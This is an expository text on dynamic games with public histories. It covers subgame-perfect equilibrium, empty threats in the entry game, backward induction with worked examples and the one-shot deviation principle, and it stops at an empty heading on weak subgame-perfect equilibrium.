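# Dynamic games with public histories: subgame-perfect equilibrium and how earlier moves constrain later play

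## Sequential games with observed moves: the basic concepts

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. In many of these situations people move in turn, as when a firm enters a market and the firm already there responds, or a buyer makes an offer and the seller accepts or refuses. A dynamic game with public histories models such a situation when every player sees all earlier moves before choosing the next one. The standard solution concept for these games is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. It requires each player's plan to be a best response to the other players' plans after every possible sequence of moves, including those the plans never lead to, and so it rules out predictions that rely on threats nobody would carry out.

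### The entry game and its tree

In a simple example, a firm (the entrant) decides whether to enter a market with a single seller (the incumbent). If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 4. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives each firm 2, or fight it with a price war, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 1. These payoffs include everything the firms care about, so the incumbent's payoff from fighting would be higher than 1 if its owner enjoyed price wars for their own sake.

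Such a game is usually drawn as a game tree. Each branching point, or node, is a position where a player has to move, the branches leaving it are the available actions, and each end point carries a payoff for every player. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, instead describes the game using histories, a formulation he credits to Ariel Rubinstein. A history is a sequence of actions from the start of the game. The entry game has an empty history (nobody has moved yet), the history "Enter", and three histories that end the game: "Stay out", "Enter, Accommodate" and "Enter, Fight". A full description lists the players, the histories that end the game, the player who moves after each of the other histories, and how each player ranks the endings. A history may also be infinite, as in a bargaining game where the players refuse every offer.

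A public history is a record of all earlier moves that every player sees before the next move. In the entry game, this means only that the incumbent knows whether entry has occurred, and the whole argument below depends on this knowledge.

### Strategies as complete plans

A strategy is a plan that specifies an action after every history at which the player might have to move. The incumbent moves only after entry, so it has two strategies, "accommodate if entry occurs" and "fight if entry occurs", and its strategy is one of these even if the entrant stays out. The number of strategies grows fast with the number of such histories. A player with two actions at each of ten histories has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies.

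"Every history" includes those that the player's own plan rules out, and these cannot be left out. In one of Osborne's examples, player 1 can choose X, which ends the game with payoffs of 2 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, or W, which gives player 2 the move. Player 2 can then choose y, which ends the game with payoffs (3, 1), or x, which returns the move to player 1. Player 1 then chooses Y, for (1, 2), or Z, for (0, 0).

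Suppose that player 1 intends to play X. Whether X is wise depends on what player 2 would do after W, which in turn depends on what player 1 would do after W and x. If player 1 would pick Y, player 2 prefers x, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 rather than 1. W would then bring player 1 only 1, so X is the better move. If player 1 would pick Z, player 2 prefers y, and W would bring player 1 a payoff of 3. A plan consisting only of "play X" would therefore omit the choice between Y and Z, which determines whether X is a good move. Osborne suggests interpreting this unused part of the plan either as what player 1 would do after reaching that position by mistake, or as what player 2 believes player 1 would do there. He concedes that each interpretation is strained in some games.

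Players may also randomize. Their plans then assign a probability to each available action after each history. A plan without randomizing is a pure strategy.

### Two Nash equilibria, one of them hollow

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only his or her own. The entry game has four combinations of pure strategies (the entrant's payoff comes first):

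| | Accommodate if entry occurs | Fight if entry occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

The strategy pair in the top left cell is a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would fall from 2 to 0 by staying out and the incumbent would fall from 2 to 1 by fighting. The top right pair is not an equilibrium, because each firm would gain by changing its strategy. The bottom left pair is not one either, because the entrant could get 2 by entering. The bottom right pair is the second Nash equilibrium, because the entrant gets 0 by staying out but would get −1 by entering against a plan to fight, and the incumbent gets 4 whichever plan it holds.

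Randomizing adds more equilibria of the same kind. If the incumbent plans to fight with probability p, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p. This is zero or less when p is at least 2/3, so any such plan forms a Nash equilibrium with "stay out".

In every equilibrium without entry, the entrant stays out because it expects the incumbent to fight. But if the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would accommodate, since accommodating gives it 2 and fighting gives it 1. Its plan to fight is a best response only because the entrant stays out, so the plan has no consequences. Van Damme (2002) analyzes a game with the same structure in the survey chapter *Strategic Equilibrium* and treats the equilibrium as an agreement between the players. The incumbent cannot commit to fighting. The entrant can work out that the incumbent would abandon the agreement after entry,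 so the entrant abandons it first by entering. The incumbent then gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have received if the entrant had believed the threat.

Entrants who learn from experience never see evidence against a threat that always deters them. Osborne discusses this problem for a similar game, in which a first player who always makes the same choice never learns how the second player would respond to the other one. If the first player occasionally makes the other choice by accident, and the second player responds optimally whenever that happens, the first player learns the response, and the equilibrium that depended on a wrong belief about it no longer holds. Accidental entry also gives the incumbent a reason to plan to accommodate. If it occurs with probability ε, the plan to fight yields 4(1 − ε) + ε and the plan to accommodate yields 4(1 − ε) + 2ε, so accommodating is better by ε,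 however small ε is.

Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* connects the entry game to an earlier argument by Chicago School economists such as McGee, who disputed the idea that a monopolist can deter rivals by threatening a price war. They objected that the war would hurt the monopolist more than sharing the market would. Rasmusen's version of the game has larger numbers and the same two equilibria, and he assumes that nobody expects the episode to happen again. This assumption matters because a firm that expects more entrants may have reasons to fight that the single game leaves out.

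### Subgames and subgame perfection

A subgame is everything that can happen after a history known to all players, treated as a game of its own. It must not separate positions that a player cannot tell apart, because that player would then know something in the subgame that he or she does not know in the full game. The full game counts as a subgame of itself, so the entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's decision after entry.

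A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the entry game, "enter" together with "accommodate if entry occurs" is a Nash equilibrium in both subgames. "Stay out" together with "fight if entry occurs" is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game but not of the subgame after entry, where only the incumbent has a move left and would gain by accommodating instead.

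Subgame perfection is a property of the plans, and one cannot read it off from what happens. Another game of Osborne's makes this plain. Player 1 chooses X or Y. After X, player 2 chooses between w, with payoffs (2, 1), and x, with (0, 0). After Y, player 2 chooses between y, with (1, 2), and z, with (0, 0). The game has three Nash equilibria in pure strategies:

- Player 1 plays Y, because player 2 would answer X with x and Y with y. Answering X with x would cost player 2 a payoff of 1, so this is the empty threat again.
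- Player 1 plays X, and player 2 would answer X with w and Y with z.
- Player 1 plays X, and player 2 would answer X with w and Y with y.

The last two produce identical play, X followed by w. Yet only the plan that answers Y with y belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because playing z after Y would give up a payoff of 2. Game theorists therefore distinguish an equilibrium, which is a set of complete plans, from its equilibrium path, the sequence of moves that occurs if everyone follows those plans. All other histories are off the path. Players' planned moves at those histories sustain the equilibrium because they determine what a player would get by deviating.

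In games this small, an analyst can find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back.

### Where the concept came from

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced games in extensive form, which specify the order of moves and what each player knows. Harold Kuhn developed the form further in a 1953 paper, *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*. Kuhn also proved that if players never forget what they knew or did, randomizing separately at each decision can produce the same outcome probabilities as randomizing once over whole plans.

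In the early 1960s, Selten ran experiments on an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, in which demand has inertia, meaning that customers shift only gradually when prices change. As he recalls in *Biographical*, written for the Nobel Foundation, the full model was too hard to analyze, but he could solve a simplified version. He found one equilibrium that looked natural and saw that the game had many others, so he defined subgame perfectness to distinguish his from the rest. The paper came out in German in 1965. He did not suspect that people would later cite it almost exclusively for that definition.

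Selten originally called the property "perfect". His 1973 paper *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* defines it in English under that name and explains that an imperfect equilibrium may prescribe "absurd modes of behavior" in subgames that the players' earlier choices rule out. The abstract of Selten (1975), *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, calls this use of the word "premature", because the definition had not removed every difficulty about unreached parts of a game. He gave the name "perfect" to a stricter concept, built on small probabilities of error, and renamed the old one "subgame perfect". Every equilibrium that is perfect in the 1975 sense is subgame perfect, but the converse does not hold. Older papers and Rasmusen's chapter use "perfect" to mean subgame perfect.

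### Perfect and almost perfect information

The entry game, like chess, has perfect information, meaning that players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Many economic models let players move simultaneously within a stage, but everyone still sees the results of all earlier stages. Game theorists call this almost perfect information.

In Selten's 1973 model, for example, several firms first decide simultaneously whether to take part in cartel negotiations. Those that take part then simultaneously propose production quotas. A quota system binds a group of firms if every member of the group has proposed it. Finally, all the firms choose how much to supply. Each firm learns the outcome of one stage before the next begins. With n firms there are 2ⁿ possible sets of participants, and each opens a different subgame. Each of the infinitely many possible systems of proposals opens a further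 subgame.

No new subgame begins halfway through a stage, because a firm choosing its quantity does not know what the others are choosing. So a subgame may itself be a simultaneous-move game with several active players. After entry in the entry game, we only had to compare two numbers. In the supply stage of the cartel model, each firm's best quantity depends on the other firms' quantities, so together their quantities must form a Nash equilibrium. A simultaneous-move game like this can have more than one Nash equilibrium.

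The order of stages in a model need not match the order in which decisions are made in time. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) considers a well-known model by Kreps and Scheinkman in which firms choose production capacity first and prices second. Real firms revise both all the time, but capacity comes first in the model because it is the longer-term decision, and a firm setting today's price has to treat it as given. Selten makes this precise with a game in which firms decide on both in every period, but the decisions take effect after different delays, perhaps two years for capacity and a day for prices. He proves that a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the simple model, applied repeatedly, is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the longer game.

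Some multistage models also include public randomization, a random signal that all players see and can use to decide what to do next.

### How an earlier move constrains later play

The actions available to a player can depend on the history of earlier moves. In the cartel model, Selten assumes that firms cannot break agreements, so a firm that has agreed to a quota cannot supply more than that amount. In the entry game, an entrant that stays out leaves the incumbent with no decision to make.

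An earlier move can also change the payoffs from later options without removing any of them. Rasmusen illustrates this with a weak lawsuit that a plaintiff brings in the hope of a settlement. Suppose filing costs the plaintiff 5, a trial would cost another 20 in lawyer's fees, and the plaintiff has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, an expected gain of 10. After filing, giving up leaves the plaintiff at −5 and going to trial at −15, so the plaintiff gives up. If the plaintiff instead pays the lawyer's 20 in advance, with no refund, giving up leaves −25 and a trial still leaves −15, so the plaintiff now prefers to go to trial. An incumbent's investment that makes a price war profitable would work in the same way.

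In both cases the earlier move changes the game that remains, and players respond to that change whatever they think about the past. An earlier move can instead change only what players expect of each other.

Suppose two players simultaneously choose B or C. Both get 2 if both choose C, both get 1 if both choose B, and both get 0 if they fail to match. Matching on B and matching on C are both Nash equilibria. Beforehand, player 1 can do player 2 a favor that lowers player 1's payoff by 0.5. The favor doesn't change the incentives in the choice between B and C, since the reduction is the same whatever happens next. Yet the players may plan to match on C after a favor and on B otherwise. Given those expectations, the favor is worth doing, because player 1 ends with 1.5 instead of 1. The plans also form a Nash equilibrium after either history, so they are subgame perfect. Matching on C regardless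 of the favor is subgame perfect as well, but player 1 then does better by not doing the favor.

Subgame perfection requires equilibrium play in every subgame, but it does not require the same equilibrium in two identical subgames, as Selten noticed in 1973. He considered it reasonable for behavior in a subgame to depend only on that subgame, since the rest of the game is strategically irrelevant once the players are in the subgame. He had to add this as a separate condition, which he called subgame consistency.

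Expectations about later play can influence an earlier move only if the remaining game has more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium and these equilibria give different payoffs to the player who makes that move. Suppose the matching game is replaced with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Not cooperating is then the only equilibrium, so player 2 will not cooperate with or without the favor, and the favor gets nothing in return. Expectations also have no influence in the entry game, because the incumbent has only one best response to entry.

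Selten notes in the lecture that the prisoner's dilemma, repeated a fixed number of times, still has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, with no cooperation in any period. Many more equilibria can exist when the number of periods has no upper limit, because there is then no period that the players know in advance to be the last.

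## Solving a finite game from the end

Backward induction can start in any game that must end, because the player who moves last only has to compare outcomes. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, introduces the method with two partners, Amy and Beth, who are dissolving a business with assets of $100,000. Amy offers either an equal split or a 70–30 split in her own favor. If Beth rejects the offer, a court gives Amy 60% of the assets and each partner pays $20,000 in legal fees, leaving Amy with $40,000 and Beth with $20,000.

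Beth moves last. Accepting gives her $50,000 or $30,000, depending on the offer. Both are more than $20,000, so she accepts either offer. Amy therefore compares $50,000 with $70,000 and offers 70–30.

This solution assumes that the partners care only about money. Bonanno also considers the case where Beth would give up $10,000 to punish an unfair offer. She would then reject 70–30, leaving Amy with $40,000, so Amy offers the equal split instead.

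### The algorithm

For any finite game of perfect information, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find a decision whose every action leads to an ending, or to a position that already has payoffs attached.
2. Pick an action that gives the player who moves there the highest payoff, and record it as part of that player's strategy.
3. Attach the payoffs that follow from this action, for all players, to the position where the decision arises. From now on, treat that position as an ending.
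4. Repeat until the opening position has payoffs.

If chance makes a move, such as a throw of dice, the analyst attaches the expected payoffs to that position.

The result is a set of strategies, because the analyst has recorded an action at every decision. A common error is to report only the path of play. With the resentful Beth, the path is "Amy offers an equal split and Beth accepts". This leaves out Beth's plan to reject 70–30, which is Amy's only reason for offering an equal split.

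### Why every finite game of perfect information has a solution

The procedure always stops because each round deals with one more decision and the game has finitely many. We now prove by induction on the length of the longest possible play that the recorded strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

If that length is one, only one player moves, and that player picks a best ending. For a longer game, we assume the claim holds for all shorter ones. Each opening action leads to a shorter game, where the recorded strategies are subgame perfect by assumption, so we only need to check the game as a whole.

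If the player who opens the game switches to a plan that begins with action a, the others' strategies after a are unchanged. The recorded strategies form a Nash equilibrium there, so the new plan gives this player at most the payoff already recorded for a. The recorded opening action has the highest such payoff, so the player gains nothing by switching. If another player deviates, the opening action stays the same and play enters a subgame in which that player cannot gain either. If chance makes the opening move, no player can gain in any subgame that may follow, so no player can gain on average. This completes the proof. Since the procedure never randomizes, the equilibrium is in pure strategies.

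The procedure also finds every pure subgame-perfect equilibrium if the analyst tries each option wherever several actions are equally good, as Apt and Simon (2022) prove in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. Each action in such an equilibrium must be a best one given what follows, so some run of the procedure picks them all.

Textbooks often credit both the method and the existence result to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his paper and found that he did not use backward induction. He even allowed play to go on forever. He mainly asked how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win, and answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. He argued that if a winning line passed through the same position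 twice, the player could have made the later moves at the first visit. Dénes König objected that the opponent might not have replied the same way the first time, and László Kalmár closed this gap soon afterwards. Schwalbe and Walker trace the first proof by backward induction to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Apt and Simon credit the general existence result to Kuhn's 1953 paper.

Zermelo's paper laid the basis for the well-known result that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Backward induction proves this for chess with a rule that ends every game. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Backward induction assigns each player one of these values at the opening position. In the equilibrium it finds, neither player can gain by deviating. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's strategy therefore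 guarantees at least that player's assigned value, whatever the opponent does. The proof doesn't establish which of the three cases holds.

### The race to 100

In another game of this kind, two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total that starts at 0. Whoever brings the total to exactly 100 wins.

From any total between 91 and 99, the player to move can win immediately. From 90, every addition leaves the opponent with a total between 91 and 99, so the player to move loses. Reaching 90 is therefore as good as reaching 100, and by the same argument reaching 80 is as good as reaching 90, and so on down to 10. The first mover starts from 0 and cannot reach 10 in one move, so the second mover wins by answering every addition of a with 10 − a.

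If the target is 100 and players may add any whole number from 1 to 10, the winning totals are 11 apart: 89, 78, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. The first mover wins by adding 1 and then answering each addition a with 11 − a. For a target T and additions from 1 to k, the second mover wins if T is divisible by k + 1. Otherwise, the first mover wins by opening with the remainder when T is divided by k + 1.

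In the version with additions up to 9, even the player who is bound to lose against correct play needs a plan in case the opponent makes a mistake, which is to move to the next multiple of 10. At a multiple of 10, every addition loses against correct play, so all are equally good. The race therefore has a huge number of subgame-perfect equilibria, all with the same winner. Experimenters have used such races to test how far ahead people reason.

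### Folding back simultaneous moves

If players move simultaneously in the last stage, as in Selten's cartel model, the analyst has to find a Nash equilibrium of the game that remains after each history leading to that stage, and replace that game with the equilibrium payoffs. The previous stage then becomes the last one, and the analyst repeats the step.

Dean (2017), in *Subgame Perfection, Forward Induction and Bargaining*, gives a simple case. Player 1 can opt out, which yields payoffs of 2 to player 1 and 6 to player 2, or enter the following game, in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 simultaneously chooses the column:

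| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **B** | −1, 3 | 1, 5 |

T is better than B for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response to T is R. The subgame's only equilibrium is therefore (T, R), with payoffs (3, 2), so player 1 enters. The full game also has Nash equilibria in which player 1 opts out because player 2 plans to play L, an empty threat like the incumbent's.

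More often the remaining game has several equilibria. In another of Dean's examples, player 1 can opt out, which gives each player 2, or enter, after which both players choose B or S. They get (3, 1) if both choose B, (1, 3) if both choose S, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matching outcomes are equilibria of this later game. In a third equilibrium, player 1 chooses B with probability 3/4, player 2 chooses B with probability 1/4, and each expects 3/4. Player 1 enters if the analyst replaces the later game with (3, 1), and opts out if the analyst uses (1, 3) or (3/4, 3/4). All three results are subgame perfect, but Dean finds opting out less convincing because a player 1 who enters has given up a sure 2 and presumably hopes for 3.

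An analyst who keeps only one equilibrium of the remaining game will therefore miss solutions. Finding them all can require solving the first stage many times. If the first stage has four possible results, each followed by a game with three equilibria, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to fill in the first stage's payoffs. In some of these, players reward or punish earlier moves, as with the favor in the matching game above.

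Some stages have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to randomize evenly, which gives each an average payoff of 0. John Nash proved that every finite simultaneous-move game has an equilibrium if players may randomize, so an analyst can always complete the folding.

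Matching pennies also shows what goes wrong when an analyst folds back across an information set, a set of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A tree has to show one player's move before the other's. If it shows player 1's first, player 2 has two positions in the tree but doesn't know which one play has reached. An analyst who solves them separately lets player 2 respond to a coin that player 2 has not seen. This solves a different game, which Apt and Simon also analyze, where player 1 moves first in full view and player 2 always wins 1. In the simultaneous game, the analyst has to solve both players' choices together.

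### Keeping every solution when there are ties

Ties in payoffs can create several solutions even if players move one at a time. Seven (2026) gives a two-move example in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*. Player 1 can stop, for payoffs (2, 1), or continue. Player 2 then chooses between stopping, for (0, 3), and continuing, for (3, 3), and gets 3 either way. If player 2 would stop, player 1 stops and gets 2. If player 2 would continue, player 1 continues and gets 3. Both (2, 1) and (3, 3) are therefore equilibrium outcomes.

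How an indifferent player would break a tie can affect that player's own payoff. A game of Bonanno's closely resembles Osborne's game with the opening moves X and W, except that player 1 is indifferent at the last decision, where player 1 gets 1 either way and chooses whether player 2 gets 2 or 0. If player 1 would give player 2 a payoff of 2, player 2 hands the move back. Player 1 would then get only 1, and so does better to take a payoff of 2 at the start. If player 1 would give player 2 a payoff of 0, player 2 ends the game at (3, 1), so player 1 lets player 2 move and earns 3.

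In longer games the analyst could run the procedure once for every way of breaking every tie, but Seven (September 2026) proves that a single backward pass is enough to find all pure equilibrium outcomes. Let E(h) be the set of endings that pure subgame-perfect equilibria can produce after history h. If h is itself an ending, E(h) contains only h. If player i moves at h, the steps are:

1. For each action a, find the lowest payoff to player i among the endings in E(ha), where ha is the history h followed by a.
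2. Let β(h) be the highest of these lowest payoffs.
3. Put into E(h) every ending from any of the sets E(ha) that gives player i at least β(h).

The rule works because the analyst can choose the equilibrium that follows each action independently. To support an action that leads to a particular ending, suppose that every other action is followed by the equilibrium that is worst for player i. If the ending gives player i at least β(h), no other action is better. If it gives less, player i would deviate to the action that defines β(h), which gives player i more in every equilibrium that could follow it.

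In the two-move example, E contains (0, 3) and (3, 3) after player 1 continues. Player 1's lowest payoff is 2 from stopping and 0 from continuing, so β is 2. The rule keeps (2, 1) and (3, 3) and drops (0, 3).

Seven also extends the example backward. Before these two moves, player 2 can stop for (3, 2), and before that player 1 can stop for (2.5, 0). From the last decision to the first, the calculation runs:

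| Decision | Stopping gives | Continuing can lead to | β | Outcomes kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 2, fourth move | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | (0, 3), (3, 3) |
| Player 1, third move | (2, 1) | (0, 3), (3, 3) | 2 | (2, 1), (3, 3) |
| Player 2, second move | (3, 2) | (2, 1), (3, 3) | 2 | (3, 2), (3, 3) |
| Player 1, first move | (2.5, 0) | (3, 2), (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 2), (3, 3) |

The game has two equilibrium outcomes, (3, 2) and (3, 3). Combining actions that each occur in some equilibrium can lead to an outcome that no equilibrium produces. For example, continuing occurs in some equilibrium at each of the first three moves, and stopping occurs in some equilibrium at the fourth, but together these actions lead to (0, 3). This is not an equilibrium outcome because player 1 continues at the third move only if player 2 will continue at the fourth.

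The same rule solves a version of the ultimatum game discussed by Apt and Simon. Player 1 claims a whole-number percentage of some good, from 0 to 100. Player 2 either accepts and gets the rest, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Player 2 is indifferent only if player 1 claims everything. Claiming 100 can therefore bring player 1 as little as 0, while claiming 99 guarantees 99, so β is 99. Two outcomes survive, (100, 0) and (99, 1).

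### When the solution is unique and when mixing matters

A game of perfect information without chance moves has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium if, at every decision, the player who moves gets a different payoff from each ending that can still occur. Each of the last movers has a single best action. Replacing each of these last decisions with the payoffs it leads to creates no ties for earlier movers, so they also have a single best action. No player randomizes in this equilibrium, because putting any probability on another action would lower that player's payoff.

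Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels (2002), in *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games*, note that a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium is typical, in the sense that almost any small change in the payoffs removes the ties. They prove that in games with ties the subgame-perfect equilibria, including those in which players randomize, form one connected set, so one can move from any equilibrium to any other by changing the strategies gradually without leaving the set.

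Ties are still common in applied models, because several different outcomes often leave a player with nothing. Apt and Simon show that all pure subgame-perfect equilibria give the same payoffs if, whenever a player gets the same payoff from two of his or her strategies, given what the others do, every other player also gets the same payoff from both. Two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss always satisfy this condition, which is why the many equilibria of the race to 100 all have the same winner.

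Otherwise, randomizing can produce results that pure strategies cannot. In an example of Demichelis and colleagues, player 1 can stop or pass the move to player 2, who can stop or pass it to player 3. If either stops, all three get 0. If both pass, player 3 chooses between the payoffs (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), and is indifferent. Player 2 stops if player 3 always picks (2, −1, 0), and player 1 stops if player 3 always picks (−1, 2, 0), because player 2 would then pass, so everyone gets 0 in every pure equilibrium. But if player 3 picks (2, −1, 0) with probability p, passing all the way gives player 1 an expected 3p − 1 and player 2 an expected 2 − 3p. Both are positive when p lies between 1/3 and 2/3. At p = 1/2, players 1 and 2 both pass and expect 1/2 each.

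*Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) identifies cases in which an analyst can ignore mixing. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, with or without chance moves, the analyst can replace each player's lottery over actions with any one of the actions it may select. This gives a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. A player randomizes only among actions that are equally good for that player, and in a zero-sum game these are also equally good for the opponent, so the replacement gives nobody a reason to change an earlier move.

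Their result for more than two players covers games with finitely many stages and no chance moves. It also requires that if one player is indifferent between two endings, all players are. The theorem as stated omits this condition, but the proof relies on it, and their counterexamples include a three-player game with a fixed total payoff. Chance moves are a problem because they can make two actions equally good on average for one player but not for the others.

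In finite two-player zero-sum games, the analyst can also combine tied best actions freely, though doing so gave a wrong answer in Seven's four-move game. Chen and colleagues apply this to an old Chinese story about the general Tian Ji, who races his three horses against the king's in three rounds. The king's horses are slightly better in each class, but Tian Ji's best horse beats the king's middle one and his middle horse beats the king's worst. If the king must name his horse first in every round, Tian Ji sends his worst horse against the king's best and wins the other two rounds. The king loses whatever order he runs his horses in, so all six orders lie on equilibrium paths.

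### What the calculation costs

Backward induction examines each action at each decision once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Checking every combination of strategies would take far longer. In the ultimatum game with whole numbers, player 1 has 101 strategies and player 2 has 2¹⁰¹, which makes about 2.6 × 10³² combinations. Backward induction needs only 101 comparisons between accepting and refusing, then one search through 101 numbers. Apt and Simon point out that it can also solve separate branches in parallel, since nothing in one branch affects the solution of another.

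Solving a game from the end is difficult when its tree is enormous. With b actions at each of n moves, there are bⁿ endings, so every additional move multiplies the work by b. In the race with additions from 1 to 9, players can reach 100 in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. We could solve it by hand only because the rest of the race depends on the current total and not on how the players reached it. We therefore need only one calculation for each of the 100 totals from 0 to 99, instead of working through the whole tree.

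Grouping histories in this way also helps in chess, but not enough to solve the full game. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games and 10⁴³ possible positions. A computer that processed 10¹⁸ positions per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to process them all. Programmers have used backward reasoning to solve endings with up to seven pieces on the board. For the full game, chess programs usually search some moves ahead and use estimates in place of payoffs, so their choices are only as reliable as those estimates.

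## Checking a proposed equilibrium one deviation at a time

Backward induction starts from the last decision, so it cannot be used in a game that may go on forever. Analysts of such games usually guess an equilibrium and then check it. To confirm that the equilibrium is subgame-perfect, they must show that no player can gain after any history by switching to another plan, and a player who moves infinitely often has infinitely many other plans. Even a player with two actions at each of ten histories has 1,023 other plans. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the check for that player to ten comparisons, one at each history.

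### The principle and its proof

A one-shot deviation is a departure from a strategy at a single history, after which the player returns to the strategy. By the one-shot deviation principle, strategies in a finite game form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain from a one-shot deviation after any history. The "only if" direction is immediate, since no player can gain from any deviation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The "if" direction requires proving that a player cannot gain by combining several deviations when none of them is beneficial alone.

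Suppose a single player can stop for a payoff of 1, or continue and then choose between L, which gives 0, and R, which gives 2. The player plans to stop at the first decision and to choose L at the second. Measured from the start of the game, changing only one of these choices doesn't raise the payoff. Continuing and then choosing L gives 0, and switching from L to R leaves the payoff at 1 because the player still stops. Changing both gives 2. The one-shot check reveals the mistake at the second decision, where R gives 2 and L gives 0. The analyst therefore has to evaluate each deviation at the history where it occurs, even if the plan never reaches that history.

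For the proof, suppose the strategies pass every one-shot check, but after some history h player i has a plan with a higher payoff than i's strategy. Among all such plans, take one that departs from the strategy at the fewest histories. Let h* be a history where it departs, with no departures after h*. From h* onward the plan is a one-shot deviation, so restoring the original action at h* gives player i at least as much. The restored plan is therefore still better than the strategy but has one fewer departure, which contradicts the choice of the plan. So no better plan exists.

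Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) give this proof in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* for games of perfect information in which every history is finite. It also works with simultaneous moves, because the other players' strategies stay the same throughout.

The proof depends on finding a last deviation, and some infinite games always have one. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) show in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* that the principle holds in any game of perfect information where each player moves only finitely often along every possible play. One example is an endless sequence of generations that each decide once.

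### Deviations that never end

If a player moves infinitely often, a deviating strategy may have no last departure from the proposed one. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, gives an example with one player, who chooses *a* or *b* in each of infinitely many periods. The player gets 1 for choosing *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. The strategy "always *b*" gives 0, and so does choosing *a* any finite number of times and then returning to *b*. "Always *b*" therefore passes the one-shot check after every history, although "always *a*" gives 1.

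An example from Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger shows that two players with identical payoffs can get stuck in the same way. Player 1 moves in odd-numbered periods and player 2 in even-numbered ones, and each can stop the game or continue. Stopping in period t gives both players −1/t if t is odd and 1/t if t is even. If nobody ever stops, both get 1. Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops, so the game ends in period 2 with 1/2 each. Player 1 doesn't want to stop, since that gives a negative payoff. If player 2 continues once in period 2, the game ends in period 4 with 1/4 each, and continuing once at a later history also lowers the payoff. But player 2 would get 1 by always continuing, so these strategies are not even a Nash equilibrium.

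In both games, a player gets the highest payoff only by doing something forever. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring that a game be continuous at infinity, which means that for every player, the largest payoff difference between two plays that agree in the first t periods shrinks to zero as t grows. In Ray's example, two plays can agree for a million periods and their payoffs can still differ by 1.

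Discounting usually guarantees continuity. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. Suppose a player gets between 0 and 10 in each period and δ is 0.9. If two plays agree in the first t periods, the player's total discounted payoffs from them differ by at most 10 × (0.9ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ⁺¹ + …) = 100 × 0.9ᵗ, which is less than 0.003 when t is 100.

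Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, proves the principle for games that are continuous at infinity, including those with simultaneous moves. Suppose the strategies pass every one-shot check, but some deviation gains a player an amount ε after some history. The proof has two steps:

1. Cut the deviation short, so that the player follows it for a long time and then returns to the original strategy. If the cut comes late enough, it changes the payoff by less than ε/2, so the shortened deviation still gains more than ε/2.
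2. The shortened deviation has a last period. Restore the original actions in that period, then in the one before, and so on. By the one-shot checks, no restoration lowers the payoff. At the end the player is back at the original strategy, which therefore gives at least as much as the shortened deviation. This contradicts the gain found in the first step.

We use continuity at infinity only in the first step, where we cut the deviation short. In the discounted game above, a deviation that gains 0.5 still gains more than 0.25 if the player abandons it after 57 periods. In Ray's example, cutting "always a" short at any point reduces the payoff from 1 to 0, so that step fails.

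Ray traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 paper *Discounted Dynamic Programming*. Dynamic programming is the study of a single decision-maker who makes a sequence of choices. Once we fix the other players' strategies, each player faces a problem of this kind, so Blackwell's reasoning applies to one player at a time. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced continuity at infinity into game theory in 1983.

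Their condition is stronger than necessary. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that in games of perfect information, under mild technical assumptions, the principle fails only if some payoff jumps upward at infinity. For an example of a downward jump, suppose a player gets 1 by stopping in any period and 0 by never stopping. Two plays that agree for a million periods can again differ by 1 in payoff, but "never stop" still fails the one-shot check because stopping gains 1.

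### Weak subgame-perfect equilibrium

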